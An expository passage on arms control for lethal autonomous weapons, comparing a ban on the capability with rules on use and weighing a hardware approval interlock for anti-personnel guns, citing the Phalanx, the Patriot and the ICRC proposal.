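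A ban on the capability for lethal autonomy would be hard to define. A gun that detects people, follows them and waits for approval to fire already has nearly everything it needs to fire without approval. A strict ban would outlaw that gun, along with the automatic modes of the Phalanx and the Patriot, so most militaries would refuse to join. A looser ban would let armies keep the software as long as they didn't install it. Inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance with either ban.

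Rules on use avoid some of this. They allow a ship to fire automatically at a missile that will arrive in 20 seconds, but forbid automatic fire in a town. They also suit weapons with several modes, since an army can change the mode when the surroundings change. But they depend on armies showing restraint when it puts them at the greatest disadvantage. The US Army told its Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but this restriction lasted only until the first war in which the mode seemed useful.

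Whether it is better to ban the capability or regulate its use probably depends on the target. People defending ships and bases may have no time to approve each shot, so a ban on the capability would lead to deaths there, and rules on use have mostly limited automatic fire to missiles and aircraft. The operator of a sentry gun watching for people on foot usually has minutes to decide, so banning the automatic mode would weaken the defense very little. The ICRC proposes roughly this split, with a ban that covers the design of autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the use of most others.

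Engineers could make the ban on targeting people harder to evade by building the approval step into the hardware. For example, the firing circuit could stay open until it received a coded signal from the operator's console, with a new signal needed for each burst. A software update could not bypass this, and inspectors could at least look for the part. An army could still remove it, and soldiers would be most tempted to do so under heavy jamming, when the signal would be blocked and the gun could not fire.
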